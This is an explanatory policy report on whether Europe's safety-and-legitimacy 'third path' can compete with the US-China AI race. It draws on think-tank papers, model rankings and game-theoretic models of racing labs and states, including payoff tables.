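# Can a safety-and-legitimacy-centred path compete with a speed-focused race in frontier AI?

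## What the third path claims and what competing would mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks. A small number of companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese, and politicians and executives commonly describe the rivalry as a race. A developer that expects a rival to build a more capable model first has a reason to move faster and take more risk, a pressure researchers call racing dynamics.

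The third path is a strategy that seeks advantage in AI through safety, legitimacy and institutional control, rather than the speed that its advocates ascribe to the United States and China. Legitimacy here means that the public and institutions accept that developers are building and using a technology rightfully. Institutional control is the power of public bodies or independent overseers to inspect, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase, or something close to it, was in use by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote afterwards in *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) that the summit had positioned France, and by implication Europe, as a "third way". Over 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

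### The argument and who makes it

*Reclaiming Europe's AI narrative* (Technopolis Group, 2026) argues that Europe's competitiveness depends less on matching its rivals' speed than on holding to a "third course" of safety, legitimacy and institutional control. The EU's AI Act, which places its heavier duties on a limited set of sensitive uses, provides the framework. In the long run, the winner may be whoever can deploy AI at scale and keep public trust, not necessarily whoever develops it fastest.

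Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, has a stake in the answer. It announced that the European Commission's AI Office had hired it to build risk models and evaluations that support enforcement of the AI Act, in a project that runs to the end of 2028. It had earlier helped the Office prepare a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the firm praises in its article as a regulatory success that deserves more credit. Technopolis discloses in the article that it works closely with the AI Office, and it acknowledges that Europe depends on foreign cloud companies, loses talent, and has overlapping digital laws that weigh most on small firms. The article includes no measurement of whether trust has sped up adoption anywhere.

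A year earlier, Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, argued for a different version. Her "third pathway" combines strict rules with aggressive industrial policy. She wants public money to attract private venture capital, a European set of chips, cloud services and software (the "EuroStack"), and clearer rules for AI with both civilian and military uses. She argues that rules without a home industry will look like bureaucratic overreach, and that Europe's real obstacles are scarce capital, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. She cites an estimate that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over a decade.

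That addition makes the claim more plausible but much harder to test. If Europe spent the €300 billion and a leading developer emerged, it would be hard to tell whether the rules had helped or the money had made up for their drawbacks, and a failure would be just as hard to interpret.

Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) applies the label even more broadly, to a shared supply chain that Europe would build with countries such as Japan, India and Brazil. The paper argues that such a coalition could work, but rejects full technological sovereignty as unrealistic for any country, including the United States.

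### Four ways caution might pay

"Safety is a competitive advantage" bundles together several mechanisms, and they can succeed or fail separately.

One is cost, because the AI Act gives companies a single set of rules in 27 countries, whereas Technopolis Group counts more than 35 AI-related acts across the US states. A firm selling throughout Europe can run one compliance process. It also gains legal certainty, meaning that the rules are clear and stable enough for it to know in advance what the law allows. ECFR makes a similar complaint about the world market, which it says has too few common rules rather than too much regulation. But this argument compares one rulebook with many. Compliance would cost even less in a market with no rules and no prospect of any, though Technopolis Group replies that an absence of rules tends to end in fragmentation. The saving also goes to every company that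 sells across Europe, OpenAI as much as France's Mistral, so it improves the European market without obviously making European firms more competitive. Legal certainty also lasts only as long as lawmakers keep to their timetable, and the EU's institutions had already voted to loosen it when Technopolis Group published.

The argument depends most on trust. Technopolis Group expects the AI Act to make AI in Europe "safer and thus adopted faster", particularly in healthcare, finance and public administration. Csernatoni adds that people who trust the privacy rules may share better data, which developers need. For safety to speed up adoption, oversight must make the product safer, buyers must notice, and safety must have been what held them back, rather than price or usefulness. They must then buy from the cautious supplier rather than a faster one that meets the same legal minimum. Csernatoni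 reports that only 11 percent of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75 percent by 2030. The figure comes from a 2024 report, too early to judge the AI Act's effect, but it shows how much room there is for adoption to grow.

Then there are launches that go wrong. Technopolis Group calls them "stop-start" deployments: a company rushes a system out, then has to pause it, defend it in court or rebuild it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, supplies an example. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recounts how its video generator Seedance produced a viral fake fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise. Hollywood studios threatened legal action, and ByteDance paused the global rollout. Governed deployment, meaning release that waits for tests, approvals or safeguards which a faster rival may skip, could avoid some of this. Whether it pays is a matter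 of arithmetic. Waiting makes commercial sense when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,H > D,$$

where $p_0$ is the chance that somebody halts a rushed launch, $p_1$ is the chance that somebody halts it even after the tests, $H$ is the cost of a halt and $D$ is the profit lost by waiting, including customers who settle with a rival in the meantime. Technopolis Group estimates none of these. The Seedance story does not settle the sign either, since Gul still ranks the model among the most capable of its kind.

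The remaining mechanism is the risk of catastrophe. Technopolis Group calls a very fast technology without brakes or steering a "systemic liability", and its article lists large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear misuse among the dangers. A disaster of that size could put the company responsible out of business and discredit the whole industry. But a cautious developer captures only part of the benefit of its own caution because of the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on everyone else. If a careless rival causes the disaster, the careful company suffers too, even though it paid for safeguards. This mechanism therefore supports a common limit on all competitors much better than it supports restraint by one developer alone.

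### The case for speed

The speed-focused side cares a great deal about who gets there first. US Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that America leads in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". Brookings recounts that the government's AI Action Plan of that July aimed to make American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and to have allies build on American technology.

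This rests on an argument about feedback. The company with the best model attracts the most revenue, which pays for computing power and the best researchers. Its users also generate data about what works. These advantages give it a good chance of building the next leading model too. Other firms design their products around its system, so its technical choices become standards without legislation. A competitor that waits falls further behind with each round and eventually loses its influence over the rules.

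The figures on Europe's position fit this story, and Csernatoni, who opposes deregulation, reports many of them. The EU attracted $8 billion of AI venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Since 2017, 73 percent of foundational AI models have come from the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider holds 2 percent. Brookings adds that Europe's promising startups tend to end up inside large American companies, which offer both capital and a vast integrated market.

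These numbers show that money, models and infrastructure gather in the same places, but not that releasing first put them there or that caution kept them out of Europe. Csernatoni credits the American and Chinese lead to state-backed investment, computing power and close ties between government and industry, and she denies that looser rules explain it. She concedes, against her own case, that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors before they start. If so, a country seen as cautious can lose founders and investment even when its actual laws would not have deterred them.

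### Three meanings of "compete"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for different achievements.

In the strictest sense, competing means having a model at the frontier. Which company leads in December 2026 depends somewhat on the test, but the leading companies are American on all of them. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 is made by Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded. It led all public models on 3 December in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and ranks first of 74 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra take the top two places on the index of the research group Epoch AI. On Arena, by contrast, where people vote between anonymous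 answers, Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places in late November, Fable 5.2 came seventh and no Chinese model reached the top 20, according to the weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026). The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka places 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are further behind, by six to seven months according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, found that Europe's best entry, Mistral's Large 4, was the top model from outside the United States and China in October but trailed several Chinese open models.

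A three-month gap between the leader and its followers is evidence for both sides. Followers catch up quickly, so a lead may be worth less than advocates of racing assume. But a leader that waits three months for approvals could lose its whole lead.

Competing can also mean winning revenue and users, for which rank matters less. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics maker, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by Gul's account. Mistral sells Large 4 partly on dependability, to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. For countries, Gulf Times' *What Europe's AI strategy should look like* argues that using a general-purpose technology widely matters more than inventing it,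 so Europe could win by spreading AI through its economy. Gul describes China as already concentrating on widespread use, which makes it hard to classify as purely speed-focused.

However, giving up the frontier does not have to mean taking the third path. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* accepts a Europe without model developers or data centres, provided that regulators review products after release instead of approving them beforehand. That would remove much of the control that Technopolis Group wants to build on.

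The third meaning is shaping the rules. The EU has often done this through the size of its market, because foreign companies adapt to EU law and then follow the same practices elsewhere, a process known as the Brussels effect. This requires customers but not a domestic AI laboratory. However, *AI preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that influence over global AI governance requires the technical capacity to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently. Brookings similarly argues that a values-based alternative will succeed only if its products stay competitive at scale. If they are right, a country that falls far enough behind at the frontier will eventually lose its influence over the rules as well.

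### Countries and companies, development and release

A cautious country and a cautious company face different problems. A country's law binds every firm that sells there, including foreign ones, so it need not give hastier firms an advantage in that market. But investment may move abroad, and developers may launch later in that country or skip it. A company's restraint does not bind its rivals, which can quickly take its customers. We therefore can't learn much about whether the AI Act helps Europe by looking at one careful company's sales, or judge whether a careful American company can prosper by looking at the weakness of European industry.

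Developers can also be cautious at two stages, when building a model and when releasing it. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, which limits what a developer can build. Slow release only delays outsiders' access to the finished model. A company that holds back a model this way gives up sales, but it can still use the model internally, even to help build the next one. A company that paces itself while its competitors don't may also fall behind in capability.

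Technopolis Group's argument is almost entirely about release and use. It denies that Europe is slowing technological progress and calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. Where that is true, nobody needs a third path, because everyone can have both. The claim that a third path can compete is meaningful only where safety takes time that a rival is not spending. Even then, the lost time can be hard to see from outside. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, so a ranking of public models can place a developer that is holding back a better model below one that has already released its best.

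## Formal models: what a cautious developer loses or gains in a race

How much that lost time hurts a cautious developer depends on what its rivals do next. Economists have studied this with game theory. They write down what each developer wants and what it can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. The results are only as good as the assumptions, and the models can't be used to find out how dangerous AI is or how much customers will pay for caution. They do show what has to be true for speed to be an advantage, and the differences between their results are informative.

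### Why speed pays when the first to arrive takes the prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later authors still argue with. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Team $i$ has a fixed capability $x_i$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is $x_i - s_i$. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the AI, which succeeds with probability $s_i$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s_i$.

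Suppose the stronger team has capability 1.0 and chooses safety 0.8, while its rival has capability 0.9 and chooses 0.6. Their performances, capability minus safety, are 0.2 and 0.3, so the weaker team wins by taking more risk, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent instead of 20. The stronger team can retake the lead by cutting its safety below 0.7, but then the rival can cut again. Since the rival can cut its safety to zero, the stronger team is certain of winning only if its own safety is below the gap in capability, which is 0.1 here.

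More teams shrink that gap. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, the best of $n$ teams leads the second best by $\mu/(n+1)$ on average. That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five, so a leader that wants to be sure of winning can choose only half as much safety with five teams as with two. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

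Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider two of these assumptions extreme: that the slightest lead guarantees a win, and that only the winner's AI can do harm. Their model adds chance, with a "decisiveness" parameter that sets how much a small lead improves a team's odds of winning. Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners on safety improves a team's odds less. Races tend to be more dangerous when the losers' systems can also do harm, because losers are usually weaker teams that cut more corners, and because each team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

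Decisiveness matters a great deal for the third path, because a cautious developer gives up less by waiting if the market supports several suppliers. Xiaomi won a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter without having the leading model, which suggests that the market for today's AI is not very decisive. It's less clear that this would hold for the far more powerful system that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

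### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at human level or above. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

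The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI is negative but firms still race. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, while a catastrophe costs every firm 300. With three firms the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, so the winner's expected payoff is $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 20$. A fourth firm raises the chance to 30 percent, and the winner's expected payoff falls to $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20$. All four would now be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on still faces the risk of catastrophe, and expects $-90$. Winning is still 70 better than losing, so the firm stays in.

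Dziuda likewise told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a limit on everyone relieves the pressure to cut safety.

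Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more money can make the race safer because developers put some of it into safety. A government that taxes or rations computing power could therefore do harm in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

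The result most favourable to a cautious developer is that if one firm can convincingly bind itself to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make, because competitors have no reason to slow down in response to a promise that management can drop next quarter. A law, or an independent overseer with the power to stop a project, might make the commitment credible when the company can't do so alone. Institutional control would then be a competitive advantage, which is close to what advocates of the third path believe.

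A government can also enter the race. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris says such a project could encourage private developers to be more careful, and mentions Switzerland as a country trying something similar. But a public project also adds competitive pressure, so it has to be cautious enough to outweigh that effect. Presumably it also needs a credible chance of finishing first, because private firms would otherwise have little reason to respond.

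Whether more competitors mean more danger depends on the model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. One plausible reason is that each player's chance of winning the prize shrinks as others join, while the threat to its survival does not.

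### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to race during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and each lab chooses how much goes to capability research. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous stages, but it also lengthens the exposure to risk at each stage.

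A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize $\Pi$ for commercial leadership. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

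Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks. For each of $N$ identical racing labs, the threshold is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is the contest's sensitivity to a head start and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With $N = 3$, $r = 0.25$ percent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary impatience, the $r$ itself, accounts for 0.25 of that. The hazard externality adds another 0.5, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest, in which a lab that gets ahead takes winning chances from the others.

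A common rule that binds every lab to the same limit needs to clear a threshold of only 0.25 percent. The calculation includes all the danger, and because the rule delays every lab equally, it doesn't change their relative positions in the race.

In the model, the racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, get through the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs jointly, capability research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Few governments would contemplate such a near-halt to capability research. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

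These results describe a scenario, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that they are not estimates. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share and chooses the contest sensitivity that produces it, so the contest's large effect on the threshold partly follows from that assumption. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if Gan removes the hazard externality first.

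With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average of the two orders drops from 65 percent to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough on their own to push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although the survey questions don't assume a full-speed takeoff. In Gan's calibration, if labs learned nothing from safety research, there would be no reason for them to slow down, either individually or under a common rule.

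Slowing down costs less time than one might expect. If $T(x)$ is the arrival date of a lab with research share $x$, then

$$2^{T(x)/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right).$$

The research share is 0.5, and 18 is the number of months at full speed. The square root appears because quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, and the powers of 2 appear because research capacity doubles every 12 months as the lab installs more chips.

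At full speed, $2^{18/12}$ is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Halving the research share to 25 percent multiplies this by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 2.59, and adding 1 back gives 3.59. The new arrival time is $12 \log_2 3.59$, or 22.1 months.

So a lab that does half the research falls about four months behind rather than eighteen, because it reaches the later stages with more chips. If its two rivals stay at full speed, its chance of winning the prize under Gan's contest formula is 27 percent instead of 33. In such a contest, a lag of about three months, like that of the best open-weight model, would lower a developer's chance of winning but would not decide the outcome.

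### Whether rivals slow down when one developer does

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow a credibly cautious firm. Gan's answer is that it depends on the prize. Starting from a position where all the labs behave alike, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2).$$

With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times that business, so the rivals don't react to a small change.

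When a competitor slows down, a lab becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But in a field of three or more labs, it also has more reason to speed up, because its chance of winning moves closer to one half, where a head start matters most. A bigger prize strengthens the motive for care.

The economists disagree partly because they treat safety differently. In the budget model, speed and safety draw on the same resources, so a firm under less pressure to hurry can spend more on safety. In Gan's model, safety effort is fixed and computing power taken from research goes to customers, so restraint helps only by giving safety knowledge more time to develop. The models also differ in what a firm commits to. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a firm that promises extra safety as well as less speed, and they find benefits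 in some environments but not all.

In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab.

The effect on the cautious lab itself follows from Gan's payoff formula, which multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the discount for arriving late and by $\Pi p + B$, where $p$ is the lab's chance of winning the prize. The last two columns of the table give the results for Gan's figures.

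| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of the prize | Value to the lab, in multiples of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 75% | 33% | 0.48 |
| One lab limits research to 10%: the cautious lab | 68% | 19% | 0.47 |
| One lab limits research to 10%: each rival | 68% | 40% | 0.67 |
| One lab limits research to 0.06%: the cautious lab | 57% | 1% | 0.38 |
| One lab limits research to 0.06%: each rival | 57% | 49% | 1.0 |
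| A common rule holds all three to 0.06% | 6% | 33% | 1.6 |

In the drastic version, the cautious lab loses about a fifth of its value, and the value of each rival roughly doubles. In the moderate version, the cautious lab loses almost nothing, because a better chance of surviving offsets its lower chance of winning, but its rivals still gain about 40 percent. A lab that cares only about its own expected value could therefore accept moderate restraint, while one that has to keep up with competitors to attract investors and staff might not. All three labs do best under the common rule.

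Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also achieves less than one might expect. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, the labs move 75 percent of their computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it falls to 4 percent if a common rule also limits research. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

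The labs in Gan's model choose a fixed research share, so they can't punish or reward each other by changing it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is danger only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

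In the strategy called pacing, the firm that is behind always races. The leader may race a little further, but then it stops and waits until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. If safety is too far behind to begin with, the leader races on without waiting.

Whether firms will pace themselves depends on the danger. When it is low, they race, and permanent pacing can't be sustained. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

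In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and has a small lead. If it races at once against a rival that always races, its payoff is 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, its payoff is 0.340. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, their formulas give 0.370. Caution therefore gains the leader about 7 percent or loses it 1.5 percent, depending on what the rival does after catching up.

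The leader has to give up its whole lead to find out, and only a leader can make this move. The danger depends on the most capable system, so a trailing firm doesn't reduce it by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh add that a slower follower makes waiting less attractive to the leader. This is a problem for a European third path, since Mistral's best model trails American and Chinese ones. The argument fits a safety-minded company at the frontier much better, if that company trusts its closest competitor to stop at the same time.

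### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut safety, since a tiny advantage decides the race. Inspection, which is part of institutional control, could therefore increase the danger if it lets developers see each other's progress.

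Emery and colleagues show that the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead wins. This information can reveal that two teams are close, in which case both compete harder, or that they are far apart, in which case both compete less. In a highly decisive race, the danger from close contests outweighs the benefit of revealing wide gaps. When chance plays a larger part, openness about capabilities is often safer than secrecy. Bitter rivalry makes every version of the race riskier, most of all when small leads are decisive.

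In these races each team chooses once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can respond to what it later learns about its rival. They assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI model. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can therefore build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes that lead larger and more tempting. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a candidate. At low levels of danger, the firms prefer to race, so transparency can't sustain pacing.

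Faster detection can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which a firm that stops development can't restart. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, and would rather stop second. Quick detection makes a unilateral stop more effective, since the rival sees it and can follow. But it also means that a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. If firms have little faith that their rival would stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

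### Whether safety can earn money in these models

In Gan's model, labs give part of their computing power to customers but get no payoff from serving them. The race models by Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, and Fudenberg and Koh also have no buyers who prefer a careful supplier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, profit depends only on the two firms' capabilities. Safety is valuable in all these models because it prevents a shared disaster. Their assumptions rule out any gain to a developer from cheaper compliance, public trust or fewer botched launches, which make up most of the argument for a third path.

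These models are therefore not evidence against the claim that trust brings in business. Gan's formula does indicate how much business it would have to bring in. In the drastic case from the table, the cautious lab does as well as it would by racing if its reputation makes its basic business $B$ about 27 percent more valuable. To do as well as its rivals, it needs $B$ to be about 2.8 times as valuable. In the moderate case, it needs an increase of roughly 70 percent to match them. These figures assume that the extra business is new. A smaller increase is enough if the cautious lab takes the business from its rivals.

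Other economists do put a price on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a supply chain in which a provider builds a general model and other firms pay to use it in their products. A customer's profit is its sales minus production costs, the provider's access fee, its own spending on safety and "safety-related costs". The provider bears no liability for accidents and no direct damage to its reputation, because it doesn't control how customers deploy the model. It can still gain from investing in safety if customers will pay more for a model that lowers their own costs. A hypothetical bank that expects €10 million of losses from a model's errors would pay up to €4 million more for a version that cuts them to €6 million. Insurance could create a similar incentive if premiums rose with the risk.

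This gives developers a commercial reward for caution, but only for preventing harm to the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A mass cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Buyers are likely to pay for reliability long before they pay to reduce such risks.

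*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar chain, in which a "generalist" builds the technology and specialists adapt it. Safety and performance are both features of the product, the partners share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist or the specialists. As the title indicates, a weak minimum can backfire. This could happen, for example, if a generalist who knows that the specialist must meet the standard leaves the safety work to the specialist. It therefore matters for the third path whether rules on sensitive uses also apply to the developer of the underlying model.

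*Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust in a game where users deal repeatedly with the same developer. Safe development costs the developer extra, unsafe development exposes users to harm, and users adjust their trust based on experience. Stronger punishment by regulators makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even take over. In this model, trust and institutional control work together, as the third path needs them to.

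A simpler calculation shows why users may not be able to do the job alone. Suppose a developer earns $b$ per period, safety costs it $c$ per period, and users discover an unsafe product with probability $d$ per period and then leave for good. If the developer values next period's income at a fraction $\delta$ of this period's, safety pays when

$$\frac{c}{b} < \frac{\delta d}{1 - \delta + \delta d}.$$

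With $\delta = 0.9$ and a 10 percent chance of discovery, spending up to 47 percent of income on safety is worthwhile. With a 1 percent chance, the limit is about 8 percent. The rare, severe dangers that worry people most about frontier AI are also the ones customers are least likely to discover by using the product. Tests and inspections could raise the chance of discovery, and a fine would add to the cost of being discovered.

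A developer can also gain from being late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can cause premature release, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience at the rival's expense. A patient developer could then save money and avoid embarrassment, even if no customer rewards its caution. If too many firms wait, though, too few enter the market, and there is less experience to learn from.

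## Strategic arguments: whether a state loses by not being first

Advocates of racing fear that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI could dominate the others permanently, whereas a company that loses a technology race can usually stay in business. If they are right, the public trust a state earns by prioritising safety and legitimacy would do little to make up for coming second.

### The case for racing

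In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument that a state loses by not being first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes his warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He considers a safety treaty fanciful because, in a close race, either side could break it and sprint to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and each would fear that the other was about to.

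*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and a rival is already racing or soon will be.

The US government talks in similar terms. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the administration's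 National Security Strategy as predicting that AI "will decide the future of military power".

According to a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, industrialisation helped Europeans to occupy or control over 80 percent of the world's land by 1914. At the height of the Second World War, Allied factories made more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers. Both examples show that industrial capacity can become military power, but not that the advantage went to whoever invented the machines.

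In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that depends less on who wins. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency as much as speed, and racing states have good reasons to keep secrets.

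### What a shared catastrophe does to the game

People who argue for racing usually treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this model is wrong if the winner has a large enough chance of losing control of its AI.

In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither state builds superintelligence. If one builds it and keeps control, it gains $W$ and the other loses the same amount. If it loses control, both suffer a catastrophe worth $-D$. If both states race, they are equally likely to win.

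The table gives one state's expected payoff for the illustrative values $W = 10$ and $D = 90$. The rival's payoffs mirror those shown.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −14 if the risk of catastrophe is 5%; −26 if it is 20% |
| **State races** | +5 if the risk is 5%; −10 if it is 20% | −4.5 if the risk is 5%; −18 if it is 20% |

At a risk of 5 percent, racing is better whether or not the rival races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, because winning alone is now worth less than nothing, but racing is still the better response to a rival that races. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

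The switch happens when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

$$\frac{W}{W + D},$$

which is 10 percent here. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent. The essay uses this result against the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence can't work for AGI because building it and "firing" it are the same act. Ash thinks restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. In this model that is true only if the catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

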